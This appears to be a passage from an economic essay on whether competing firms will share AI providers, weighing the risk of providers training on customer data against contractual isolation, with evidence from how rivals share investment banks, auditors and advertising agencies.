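They think the incentive is strong because investors have valued AI providers on the expectation of very rapid growth, which will require new data, better models and new markets. A provider already serves many industries, so an obvious next step is to sell those industries' products itself. The data it acquires would also widen its lead over open-weight models, making its customers more dependent on it and more willing to hand over data.

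Businesses are most exposed when the information they share is close to the product they sell, as with software companies, law firms and investment managers. A fire-truck maker is safer for now, because a provider that knows how to price a fire truck cannot build one. The startup that sells bid agents to the truck maker is in more danger. Dinneen and Vagle expect manufacturers to become vulnerable later, if they rent industrial robots that collect data while working.

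They distinguish four routes, according to whether the provider acts openly or covertly and whether it retains data or uses continual learning. For a manufacturer's bids, the routes might look like this:

| | Retained data | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The provider offers its best model only to firms that let it keep their bids for training | The provider offers its best model only in a version that learns from every session |
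| Covert | The provider breaches its contract or exploits a gap in it, and trains the next model on stored bids | The model's weights absorb the lessons during use, and the provider stores no bids |

Firms may also openly agree to let a provider learn from their data, in return for payment or access to a model with specialised knowledge of their industry. Covert learning through continual learning would be the hardest route to detect, because there would be no archive of customers' text to find. To prevent it, a customer would need a promise that the provider will not train on its sessions, as well as zero data retention.

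Dinneen and Vagle write that it is unclear whether, or how far, AI providers do any of this now. Providers deny training on business customers' data, and the essay cites no case of a provider caught doing so. Its argument rests mainly on providers' incentives and on contracts and laws that Dinneen and Vagle consider too weak to stop determined providers. They also concede that a provider may be unable to reconstruct tacit knowledge from prompts and files, and that competition among frontier providers could leave none strong enough to coerce its customers.

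### Providers inside their customers' businesses

The providers' own announcements are better evidence of their plans. On 11 May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls and majority-owns, with more than $4 billion of initial investment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro, which will supply about 150 engineers and other specialists. They will work inside customers' organisations, work with managers to choose a few processes, and connect OpenAI's models to the customers' data and tools.

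The new company's investment partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. OpenAI writes that the arrangement will help it to "generalize the most effective solution patterns" and bring the lessons to more organisations. It is openly planning to learn across customers, but this does not require training on their data. An engineer who has set up a bid agent at one manufacturer will do it faster at the next, as any consultant would. The risk to the first manufacturer depends on whether the engineer carries over a general pattern, such as how to read a long specification, or the manufacturer's private method for deciding which contracts to chase.

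A week earlier, Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) announced a similar venture with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The venture serves mid-sized companies, including manufacturers and community banks, and its engineers work alongside Anthropic's. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the venture is now called Ode and has about 160 senior engineers.

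AI providers compete with consultants. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, describes Anthropic's venture as a direct competitor to the world's largest consulting firms. Several of these firms, including Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, are already Anthropic partners that help large companies use Claude. Despite this competition, McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini invested in OpenAI's new company.

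Software companies face a more direct threat. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's industry-specific tools endanger companies that build their own tools on its models. 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives the design company Canva as a recent example. Some investors have warned developers that Anthropic may reserve its most advanced technology for its own applications. The summary also gives two reasons to keep selling model access: it still brings Anthropic and OpenAI billions of dollars, and a market leader that cut off its competitors would invite antitrust investigations.

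A provider can enter a market without using any customer's secrets. For example, it may learn from its sales alone that bid agents are popular. Evidence that providers enter markets therefore supports what Dinneen and Vagle argue about incentives, but it is only weak evidence that providers acquire customers' knowledge to do so.

### Whether a threatened customer leaves

Some companies that see their provider as a rival are reducing their dependence on it. The same Chinese summary reports that Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have begun training their own models.

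Cursor's experience also shows that when one provider withholds access, a capable competitor can step in. The State of AI reports that OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would withdraw access after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent in August 2026. OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Within hours, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude inside Cursor, even though it sells a competing coding tool.

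A test closer to Patel's prediction came in June, when Anthropic began keeping all chats with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, for thirty days. Companies that insisted on zero data retention could not use Fable 5. Anthropic says it needs the data for safety work and does not train on it. Dinneen and Vagle still see the rule as a sign that a provider with an unmatched model can change its terms.

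Customers were angry. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to companies who described "an almost allergic reaction" among them. On 19 August OpenAI publicly repeated that it offers full zero data retention to business customers. Pricing also gives OpenAI an opportunity to win customers. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, and OpenAI has responded with more flexible terms.

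Forlini does not report how many companies left Anthropic. Companies could also switch to open-weight models, but she notes that these require more technical skill and may not match the best models at tasks such as coding and financial analysis.

A firm has to weigh that loss of quality against the protection it gains by leaving, which may be smaller than it expects. Suppose that, over five years, the best model would earn a manufacturer €2 million more than the best safe alternative, and that the provider's entry into its market would cost it €20 million. Leaving pays only if it lowers the chance of that entry by more than ten percentage points. If the other nineteen makers stay, the provider can learn the trade from them, and one departure may hardly change the odds. Leaving may therefore not protect a firm from the new competitor Karp warns of unless many others leave too. A firm that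 fears a leak of its own price list, by contrast, can prevent it by withholding the list.

Under Patel's bargain, a provider needs a large lead before it can demand training rights, yet its customers' data is supposed to create that lead. It would have to get well ahead by other means first, such as better research or more computing power. If two or three providers are close when continual learning arrives, any of them that demands training rights will give the others a selling point, as Anthropic's retention rule did for OpenAI. If one is far ahead, a fire-truck maker that refuses its terms will have to bid with a worse agent against competitors that accepted them.

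## The case that rivals will share a provider behind contractual walls

A fire-truck maker can use the same provider as its competitors, on terms that keep its material away from them, and so get a first-rate agent without letting the provider train on its bids. Contractual isolation is a supplier's promise, backed by technical separation, that one customer's data will not reach or benefit another. People who expect this arrangement to prevail think firms want secrecy from their rivals much more than they want a supplier to themselves. Customers would then concentrate on the most capable providers without pooling their knowledge, as in the example of twenty truck makers that all use one model.

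Some of the companies most worried about their data have behaved roughly this way. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) describes how Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models through its own software. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, and Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks. Nvidia could keep its internal work on its own Nemotron models, an option few manufacturers have.

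Providers have responded by offering stronger data protections. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which Forlini describes as adding storage to zero data retention, with an option for customers to hold the data themselves. On 2 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In the South Korean news report *'모델' 다음은 '데이터 통제권'···오픈AI·앤트로픽, 기업용 AI 보안 승부*, 유 (2026) interprets such features as an attempt to win over companies that fear leaks by giving them control of their data.

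### Dependence and covert training

Friedman thinks the providers' published terms "strongly rebut" the claim that business customers' conversations routinely end up in general models, and he considers dependence on one provider the greater danger. A truck maker may own every bid its agent has drafted, but the instructions, tests and connections that make those bids useful may work properly with only one provider's model. The provider could then raise its prices, and the maker might pay because rebuilding the system would cost more.

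Friedman would accept this dependence for routine drafting but keep tighter control of work that is valuable or specific to the firm. He also distinguishes privacy from openness, because a closed model behind a strong barrier can protect data better than an open-weight model on a badly secured server.

Dependence is a poor reason to avoid a provider that rivals use. A truck maker could become just as dependent on a provider that serves none of its rivals. If Friedman has ranked the dangers correctly, firms should want systems they can move to another provider, but have less reason to want separate providers from their rivals.

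Aaron Holmes and Rocket Drew of The Information reach a similar judgement in *Are AI Providers Really a Threat to Their Customers?* They call the real threat "far more subtle" than the providers' rivals suggest, and say it comes from high-level usage data and from chats that customers share voluntarily. For example, a sales engineer who clicks thumbs-down on a draft bid may send Anthropic the whole conversation, including the prices. Friedman notes that Anthropic may use such feedback for training, although a customer's administrators can disable the button.

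Usage data is harder to assess because outsiders know little about what it contains. OpenAI says it uses this data only to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises what it collects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. A count of the bids that twenty makers drafted last month would reveal almost nothing about any one price, but it could help a provider decide whether to sell bid software.

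### When sharing pays

Firms faced the same choice long before AI agents. In *Poaching and the Misappropriation of Information*, Clemons and Hitt (2004) define "poaching" as a supplier deliberately using information it received for a job to benefit itself at the customer's expense. In their model, a company can make its product itself or hire a more efficient manufacturer, which might pass the company's know-how to another seller. Hiring the manufacturer pays if the company's share of the savings exceeds the profit it would lose to that seller. The loss depends on how much the two sellers' markets overlap. A truck maker would lose little if its methods helped a hospital, but a lot if they helped a rival bidding for the same orders.

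For AI agents, the condition for using a shared provider can take this form:

Q > p × L + E

Q is the provider's quality advantage, measured as the extra profit a firm expects over the best alternative that no rival uses. p is the chance of a leak to a rival, and L is the loss a leak would cause. E is the expected loss from the provider becoming a competitor, which is the chance that it does so multiplied by the damage. Only the risk that sharing adds should count, because intruders can also break into a firm's own servers, and a provider can enter a market without this particular customer's help.

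The figures in this example are invented. Over five years, a shared provider's agent would earn a truck maker €2 million more than the best private alternative. A leak of the maker's costs and prices would cost it €30 million, and without isolation the chance of a leak is 8 percent. Using the provider also raises by one percentage point the chance that the provider will enter the maker's market, which would cost the maker €20 million.

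0.08 × €30m + 0.01 × €20m = €2.4m + €0.2m = €2.6m

The expected losses exceed the €2 million advantage, so the maker should refuse. Now suppose isolation cuts the chance of a leak to 1 percent and adds €0.4 million to the bill.

0.01 × €30m + 0.01 × €20m + €0.4m = €0.3m + €0.2m + €0.4m = €0.9m

The maker now gains €1.1 million by sharing, although its secrets are worth as much as before.

The maker's choice also depends on how good the alternative is. If open-weight models improved until the shared provider's advantage was only €0.8 million, the maker should refuse to share a provider even with isolation. Secrecy therefore divides the market most easily when the leading models are not far ahead of the rest.

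A firm can also apply the condition to each task separately, as Nvidia appears to do. A truck maker might suffer little harm if its technical drafting leaked, but it could lose several orders if its pricing did. It might then send nine-tenths of its work to the shared provider and use a private model to price its bids.

### How secrecy could concentrate supply

A provider has to pay for isolation and for proof that it works, including auditors, security certificates of the kind cloud companies already hold, and separate environments for sensitive customers. Some of these costs rise with each customer, but many are fixed. If the fixed costs came to €30 million a year, a provider with 3,000 customers would need €10,000 from each to cover them, while one with 30 would need €1 million. Stricter demands for confidentiality could therefore drive small providers out of the market.

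Something similar happened when the European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018, raising the cost and legal risk of handling personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the companies that supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and hosting. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors fell by 15 percent for EU residents. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration rose by 17 percent. The increase came mainly from vendors that used personal data, especially those owned by Google and Facebook.

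Johnson and colleagues suggest that larger firms have more resources for compliance. Customers may also choose these firms for better products or because they "limit legal risk by offering superior regulatory compliance," as MediaPost's *Fruit of GDPR less vendor competition* quotes the researchers. Both explanations could apply to AI providers. But Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 and persisted only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators scrutinised most. The websites were also obeying a law about their visitors' data, whereas a truck maker is protecting its own secrets and can decide how much protection to buy.

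Fixed costs give an advantage to the company that builds the secure environment, which need not be the model's developer. Friedman points out that cloud companies can run open-weight models for customers who lack the staff to do it themselves. A small developer could also offer its model inside a cloud company's certified environment. Demand for confidentiality would then concentrate hosting but leave several models in use.

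Reputation could also favour large providers. A provider has reason not to misuse a customer's data if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the future profit it would lose, exceeds what it would gain. If the gain is €50 million, a provider that would lose €10 billion has reason to stay honest when the chance of discovery is above 0.5 percent, while one that would lose €200 million has reason to only when it is above 25 percent. However, a large provider might also gain more from misuse, because it could sell a model improved with the data to more customers.

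Clemons and Hitt add a reason to use few suppliers. The chance of poaching rises at least in proportion to the number of independent suppliers that hold the information, and a customer with many suppliers can hardly tell which of them leaked it. Firms usually hire several suppliers to avoid depending on one, but a firm that follows Friedman's advice and keeps a second provider ready may have to expose its secrets to both. It can limit the exposure by giving each provider different work. Clemons and Hitt describe a credit card company that split its software projects among contractors so that none could reconstruct the entire system.

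Baccara (2005), in *Outsourcing, Information Leakage and Consulting Firms*, shows how fear of leaks could create a monopoly. In this model, firms invest in ways of cutting costs and may hire a contractor, who learns their methods and can sell them to rivals. Many contractors compete at the start, but if contractors end up selling information, all the firms that invested hire the same one. They prefer a single contractor because a second would sell the same know-how, which would lower its price and lead more rivals to buy it.

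Baccara considers the result consistent with management consulting, where McKinsey had 40.6 percent of the market in 2001. But many other things could explain that share, and the model depends on contractors reusing information, which AI contracts restrict. In another case in the model, which is closer to isolation, contractors fully control what they learn, so nothing leaks by accident. Every firm then invests and outsources, and nobody sells information, because a contractor would charge so much for it that firms prefer to develop their own methods.

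Buyers will probably also favour a supplier that doesn't compete with them. This may put the largest AI providers at a disadvantage, because they have begun selling consulting and industry software. Buyers might prefer a cloud company that stays out of their industries, even if its models are slightly worse.

### Where the walls would fail

Customers may be unable to tell whether isolation works. Dinneen and Vagle argue that customers can hardly ever detect misuse, because only the provider knows exactly what it trained on. Reuters mentions claims that OpenAI may have trained models on user data to help solve a mathematics problem, and a customer cannot check such a claim from its own records. Suppose the truck maker thinks it equally likely that isolation works as promised, with a 1 percent chance of a leak, or does nothing, with an 8 percent chance. The average chance of a leak is then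 4.5 percent, and the gain from sharing shrinks from €1.1 million to €50,000.

Baccara's model suggests that advanced firms would be the first to leave a shared provider. When contractors have no control over what they learn, the market can split into advanced firms that do the work themselves and less advanced firms that outsource it. This happens only if outsourcing saves a moderate amount. If the savings are large enough, every firm outsources and nobody invests in better methods.

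Even reliable isolation is not enough if one leak would be ruinous. A 1 percent chance of a leak that would cost the truck maker €200 million is an expected loss of €2 million, which cancels the entire quality advantage. A maker that would go bankrupt from such a loss should be even more cautious, since it could not recover the money in better years. It also could not get the secret back. Dinneen and Vagle doubt that a court would order a provider to delete a whole model because it had absorbed one customer's trade secret.

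Isolation also doesn't stop a provider from competing with its customers, which is Karp's worry. Clemons and Hitt describe a large travel agency that formed an alliance with a small local one, learned its market for two or three years, and then opened an office in the same building. The large agency was willing to honour the other terms of the agreement, but the small agency's customers were already leaving. With the truck maker's figures, a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance that the provider enters its market would cancel the whole quality advantage, even if leaks were impossible.

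A firm that expects such competition may still share its data. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (2025) models a content company that decides how much data to give a competing AI company, which then decides how much expert data to buy. Under some conditions, the content company would even pay the AI company to take its data.

### What each view predicts

| View | Supply of capability | Customer knowledge | Across-customer learning | What rivals do when one provider is best |
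|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy keeps systems separate | Divided among many | Stays with each firm | Little | Avoid a provider that serves a competitor |
| One provider learns from everyone | Concentrates in the provider with the most work | Flows to that provider | Extensive, and the source of its lead | Accept training on their data |
| Rivals share behind walls | Concentrates in a few trusted providers | Stays in separate tenants | Little beyond usage data and voluntary feedback | Share the provider and demand isolation |

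Market shares cannot show whether a leading provider learned from all its customers or built the best model without doing so, because capability concentrates in both cases. Customers' reluctance to hand over data is also ambiguous. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as finance, biotech and energy, but that many companies are wary of trusting them with it. A bank that refuses to provide training data might be avoiding shared providers altogether, or it might still use Claude every day.

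## Whether rivals avoid sharing banks, auditors and advertising agencies

Companies trusted outside suppliers with their secrets long before AI agents existed. An investment bank must learn a company's plans before selling the company's shares, an auditor examines its accounts, and an advertising agency may hear about a new product months before the public does. Any of these suppliers could also work for a competitor. Large American companies have tended to avoid banks that serve a close rival, but nearly all of these companies use one of the same four audit firms.

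### What happened when banks merged

Asker and Ljungqvist (2008), in *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets*, studied underwriters, the investment banks that sell companies' new shares and bonds to investors. In American records since 1975, the proportion of underwriters with two or more share-issuing clients among an industry's largest companies rarely rose above 5 to 10 percent. One chief executive told a banker, "If you talk to my competitors, you are no longer welcome here." In 1987 Citicorp asked its bank, First Boston, to withdraw from a group selling securities for a competitor, Manufacturers Hanover. First Boston denied any conflict.

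With so many banks and industries, the pattern might have arisen by chance, so Asker and Ljungqvist used bank mergers to check. If two banks each serve one large company in an industry and then merge, the two companies share a bank without having chosen to. Asker and Ljungqvist looked at the ten largest companies in each industry between 1975 and 2003 and counted how many picked a different lead bank for their next issue after such a merger.

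| What had happened to the company's bank | Share issuers that switched | Bond issuers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| It merged with the bank of one of the industry's three largest companies | 94.4% (17 of 18) | 85.7% (12 of 14) |
| It merged with a bank that had no large client in the industry | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| It did not merge | 49.5% | 63.3% |

The second row shows how many clients leave after a merger for other reasons, such as upheaval at the bank. After adjusting for the bank's reputation, the length of the relationship and similar factors, Asker and Ljungqvist estimated that a newly shared bank raised switching by about 31 percentage points among share issuers and by 28 to 35 points among bond issuers.

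These large effects come from very few cases. Of 202 bank mergers, only 12 brought together large share-issuing clients from the same industry, and 19 brought together large bond-issuing clients from the same industry. If two of the seventeen share issuers that switched banks had stayed, the switching rate would have been 83 percent instead of 94.

### Why deregulation points to leaks

A company might dislike sharing a bank with a rival for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The bank's specialists could be busy with the rival's deal when the company needs them, or the bank could help one client take over the other. Both problems can arise even between companies that don't compete for customers.

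Deregulation helps to separate these worries from the fear of leaks. Before the United States opened its wholesale electricity market in 1992, two regional power companies belonged to the same industry but did not compete. Each could worry about the bank's attention or a takeover, but neither would have lost sales if the other had learned its plans. Deregulation introduced competition, which raised L, the loss a leak would cause, in the supplier-choice condition Q > p × L + E. If companies had avoided shared banks only because they worried about busy bankers or takeovers, they would have done so before deregulation too.

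Asker and Ljungqvist examined the ten years around deregulation in industries such as airlines, trucking and electricity. Before deregulation, they found no sign that share issuers avoided banks with ties to one of the industry's three largest companies. Afterwards, such a tie reduced a bank's chance of winning the lead role by 32.8 percent. To check this result, they assigned the deregulation dates to random groups of industries that had not been deregulated. In 500 such trials, they found a significant change 5.6 percent of the time, about what chance alone would produce.

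The before-and-after difference for share issuers, based on 126 deals, falls just short of significance at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.058). The difference for bonds was not significant. Deregulation can also set off a wave of takeovers, so companies may have become more afraid of a bank that could help a hostile bidder. Leakage is still the best explanation for the whole pattern, but this test does not completely rule out the takeover explanation.

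### The appeal of a rival's former bank

Asker and Ljungqvist also compared two kinds of bank that know a rival's business. One still works for the rival, and the other has recently lost it as a client. Both have experience of the industry and inside knowledge of the rival, but only the first is in a position to carry secrets back. If α measures how attractive the first bank is and γ how attractive the second is, then:

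α = industry expertise + knowledge of the rival + cost of possible leaks

γ = industry expertise + knowledge of the rival

α − γ = cost of possible leaks

A company issuing shares was about 55 percent less likely to choose a bank that posed a risk of leaks than one that did not. For companies issuing bonds, the estimated chance of choosing the risky bank fell to zero.

Companies did not object to learning a rival's secrets. A bank that had once served a company's main rival was between 42 and 132 percent more likely to win that company's business, depending on how Asker and Ljungqvist defined a lost client. This gives a company a reason to stay with its bank, because if it leaves, the bank has less incentive to protect its secrets and becomes more attractive to its competitors.

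Banks appear to profit when rivals avoid sharing them. In the ten years around deregulation, their fees on share issues rose by 0.52 percentage points of the money raised, or $520,000 on a $100 million issue. Asker and Ljungqvist think companies had fewer acceptable banks and therefore less bargaining power. They acknowledge that banks may also have had more work, because a company facing new competition is harder to assess.

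All these figures come from the 2008 working paper. The published article, Asker and Ljungqvist's *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (2010), also reports that companies avoid sharing a bank only when they compete with each other. It adds that the desire to avoid sharing a bank had a substantial effect on corporate investment.

### Auditors leave less room to choose

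A public company in the United States must have an auditor, and a large one has few to choose from. According to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit and investigative arm of Congress, the Big Four accounting firms audited more than 78 percent of American public companies in 2003. Those clients made 99 percent of all public companies' sales.

Some companies still object to sharing. When the auditors of Coca-Cola and PepsiCo merged to form Ernst & Young, the new firm dropped PepsiCo, reputedly under pressure from Coca-Cola. Zhao (2021) recounts the case in *The Impact of Trade Secrets Law on Auditor Sharing Among Peer Companies* and describes three tests by Aobdia, another accounting researcher. The first used mergers between large audit firms, much as Asker and Ljungqvist used bank mergers. The second used cuts in import tariffs, which increased competition and so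 made leaks more damaging. The third used the weakening of noncompete enforcement in Texas in 1994. Employees could then take secrets to a competitor more easily, so sharing an auditor added less to the risk of leaks.

Rivals avoided sharing an auditor when leaks became more damaging, and shared more readily when doing so added less danger. In *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, the doctoral dissertation behind this work, Aobdia found that this reluctance was clearer in concentrated industries and among secretive manufacturers. There was also some evidence that auditors charged more to clients who worried about leaks.

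The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced its clients to find new auditors. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, studied 527 that moved to the Big Four. For each client, they identified the three companies in its industry just above it in size and the three just below. If an auditor already served one of the smaller three, the client's odds of choosing it were 17.5 percent lower. They found no significant effect when the auditor served one of the larger three, perhaps because a smaller company has more to gain from a leak and a larger one has more to lose.

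They then looked at companies that already used a Big Four auditor when a former Andersen client arrived. If the new client was a larger rival, the existing client's odds of leaving rose by 61.1 percent. Only about 5 percent of companies changed auditor in a year, so this would raise the rate to roughly 8 percent. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level.

Andersen's former clients also had few auditors to choose from if they wanted to avoid sharing one with a rival. On average, between two and three of the four remaining auditors already served at least one of the six companies closest to the client in size.

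### When rivals choose the same auditor

Similar companies often have good reason to share an auditor, because an auditor who already understands how a truck maker should account for a three-year order can do a better audit of another truck maker. According to Zhao's summary, *To Share or Not to Share* (Bills, Cobabe, Pittman and Stein, 2020) found that companies become more likely to use the same auditor as their products become more alike. The tendency is weaker where a leak would do more harm, which the researchers judged by the competitiveness of the industry, the company's position in it and its spending on research. Most of the experienced audit partners they surveyed remembered a client or prospective client raising the subject of leaks.

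Winning a prominent client can even help an auditor attract that client's competitors. University of Michigan's *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* reports that when one of the then Big Six auditors won a major client, other companies in the same industry became 24 percent more likely to hire that auditor. When an auditor lost an industry leader that wanted a better audit, others in the industry became 36 percent more likely to dismiss it. These companies seem to have treated the leader's choice as a sign of quality and cared more about that than about the risk of sharing an auditor.

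Shareholders may also prefer a shared auditor. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) describes a study by Young Hoon Kim of nearly five million yearly pairings of companies in the same industry. Pairs with an investor in common were 4.2 percent more likely to share an auditor. After the investment company BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors in 2009, companies newly brought under common ownership by the deal were 7.9 percent more likely to share an auditor with their peers. An investor who owns part of both companies loses little if business moves from one to the other, and can compare their accounts more easily when the same auditor has checked them.

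Sharing a lender may help rivals at their customers' expense. A bank that has lent to two competitors could lose a lot if a price war ruined one of them. *Common Lender, Ex-Banker Director, and Corporate Investment* reports that competing companies with the same lender raise their markups, and Poberejsky (2024), in *Bank lending relations and downstream competition*, estimates that common lending lowers their investment rates by 3 percentage points. Companies that gain from softer competition have less reason to insist on separate suppliers.

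Zhao's own study suggests that secrecy can push companies towards the largest suppliers. It examines what happened when state courts adopted a doctrine that lets a company stop an employee from joining a competitor where the employee would inevitably reveal its trade secrets. After adoption, fewer secrets leak through job changes, so any leak through an auditor matters more. Across 226,600 yearly pairings of companies from 2000 to 2017, adoption had no effect on auditor sharing on average. Companies with trade secrets became less likely to share an audit office with a competitor, but sharing increased among those that used the largest audit firms. Zhao attributes this to clients' greater trust in large firms, which have more reputation and money to lose if they leak.

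### One firm, different partners

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads an audit and deals with the client's management. Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2020), in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that competitors were significantly less likely to use the same partner when they had more to fear from leaks, but this fear did not stop them from using the same office of the same audit firm. Competitors with no such worries could gain from sharing a partner, through lower fees and fewer accounting errors.

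Rivals that use separate partners at one audit firm are the closest parallel in auditing to rivals that use one AI provider in separate tenants. The level of separation they demand strongly affects market concentration. If ten competitors each insist on a separate audit firm, they need ten firms able to audit a large company. If they only insist on separate partners, all ten could use one office, which protects their secrets without creating business for other suppliers.

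Rivals that use different partners at the same audit firm have weaker protection than rivals that use different firms. Two partners in one office report to the same managers, may share junior staff and can talk over lunch. They also have professional reasons to talk. *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices* finds higher audit quality where partners have more opportunity to share industry knowledge. A conversation about how truck makers estimate warranty costs can improve both audits, but it can also reveal what one maker expects to pay.

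Zhao found that companies with trade secrets avoided sharing an audit office with rivals, while Kang and colleagues found no such avoidance. The results may be compatible, since Zhao's finding reverses for clients of the largest audit firms. Those clients may trust the firms to keep rivals' information separate. Neither study suggests that secrecy leads most competitors to insist on different audit firms.

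### Whether the fear is justified

Companies that worry about leaks through a shared auditor may have reason to. Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026), in *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, looked for signs of knowledge passing between clients by counting how often companies cited each other's patents. Pairs that used the same local audit office did this 6.6 percent more than comparable pairs, and the difference was 8.6 percent when both companies invested heavily in innovation.

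Similar companies might choose the same audit office and also cite each other more, even if the auditor plays no part. Tian and colleagues therefore used Andersen's collapse, which left some companies sharing an office by accident. These companies' citations of each other rose by 6.0 percent compared with pairs that still had different offices, and only after the new auditors had had time to get to know the companies.

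Patents are public, so the result does not show that auditors reveal secrets. An auditor might only mention that a published battery design looks commercially promising. But that opinion may come from seeing another client's sales forecasts, so a confidential document can influence advice without anyone repeating its contents.

Aobdia's dissertation gives more reason for concern. Companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising. Arthur Andersen's collapse broke the connection between its former clients, and Aobdia used this to argue that sharing an auditor had caused some of the similarity.

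Some companies seem to seek such knowledge deliberately. *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance* (Kleppe, 2020) studied companies that hired an auditor soon after a competitor had dismissed it. The hiring companies' operating performance improved significantly, and they paid the auditor a premium that better auditing did not appear to explain. Companies planning to improve their operations might also be more likely to change auditor, which would explain part of the improvement. But the finding matches the preference Asker and Ljungqvist found for a rival's former bank, and suggests the fear has some basis.

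### Separate agencies under one owner

Advertising has the most explicit rules. Advertisers' contracts commonly bar an agency from working for a direct competitor, and advertisers negotiate over what counts as one. A carmaker might object to another carmaker but accept a motorcycle brand. The agency learns launch dates, budgets and product weaknesses found in market research, so a competitor could use almost anything in its files.

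These rules limit how large one agency can grow, because each client it wins prevents it from serving that client's competitors. Holding companies got around this limit by owning several agencies, each with its own name, offices and staff. Marion Harper built Interpublic on this idea in the early 1960s. One agency could serve a soap maker while another served that soap maker's rival.

Clients do not always accept the arrangement. When Saatchi & Saatchi bought the Ted Bates agency in 1986, it lost several large advertisers that objected to having a competitor in the same group. Still, the model has survived, and ownership has become more concentrated. Omnicom completed its purchase of Interpublic in November 2025, so two groups of agencies that used to compete for accounts now have the same owner. Counting agencies would make the industry look much more divided than counting owners. These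 customs and individual cases cannot isolate the effect of fearing leaks, as the deregulation test does, but they show how a supplier can satisfy a demand for separation while its owner keeps growing.

### How many suppliers secrecy requires

Banking offers the best evidence that secrecy can help new suppliers enter a market. From 1987, American regulators gradually allowed commercial banks to underwrite securities. These banks had few underwriting clients, so a company could hire one without sharing it with a rival. By 2004 they had 70 percent of bond underwriting and 38 percent of stock underwriting. Asker and Ljungqvist think companies' desire to avoid sharing banks with rivals helped them enter. Large companies began using two or three banks each, while a typical bank still had no more than one large client per industry.

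However, the successful newcomers included Citigroup and JP Morgan Chase, which were already enormous. The law had kept capable suppliers out of the market, and clients' desire for secrecy helped them once they were allowed in. Secrecy might also draw truck makers to a small AI developer, if its model were good enough to write their bids.

Companies' reluctance to share auditors did not produce new large audit firms. ProMarket reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for audits of the smallest public companies fell from 1,400 to about 800 between 2002 and 2006. The market remained highly concentrated for companies with revenues above $500 million, so those with the most valuable secrets had the fewest auditors to choose from. *Have Second Tier Auditors Impacted Auditor Concentration* cites earlier research which found that an industry's four largest companies became more likely to share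 auditors after Andersen disappeared. Companies had fewer ways to avoid sharing an auditor with rivals because Andersen's disappearance left four large auditors instead of five, and a law passed that year restricted the other services a company could buy from its auditor.

The banking market could be highly concentrated even if no company shared a bank with a rival. If every industry had three large companies that refused to share a bank, three banks could still serve the whole economy, each taking one company from each industry. If the banks were equal in size, the index would be 3 × 33.3², or about 3,333, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

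Secrecy therefore sets only a minimum number of suppliers, equal to the size of the largest group of rivals that all refuse to share a supplier with one another. Twenty fire-truck makers that all refused would need twenty AI providers. The banking evidence points to a much lower minimum, because companies strongly avoided banks used by the top three firms in their industry but were less strongly and less consistently reluctant to use the banks of firms ranked fourth to tenth. If AI buyers behave similarly, their secrecy might sustain three or four providers but do little to sustain a tenth.

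### People who remember and software that can be reset

American rules make audit partners leave a client after five years, as Niccum (2021) explains in *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds*. The rules are meant to stop the relationship from becoming too friendly, but partners still take five years of knowledge about that client to the next one. Contracts and professional duties restrict what partners may say, though they can hardly stop partners from thinking of that knowledge when a competitor asks for advice.

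A well-isolated model with fixed weights, by contrast, carries nothing from Firm A's bid to Firm B's, which no bank or auditor can offer. If companies accept different partners in the same office, they have even more reason to accept a well-isolated AI system. Stronger legal protection seems to have a comparable effect on dealings between people. *Safeguarding proprietary information in the supply chain and relationship-specific investments* finds that customers invest more in a supplier relationship when the supplier's state adopts the doctrine that Zhao studied.

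The comparison is less favourable to AI once the provider stores anything. A partner may remember that a client's prices were high last year but probably cannot recite them, whereas a log contains the whole price list. One intruder could also copy the logs of all twenty truck makers in a night.

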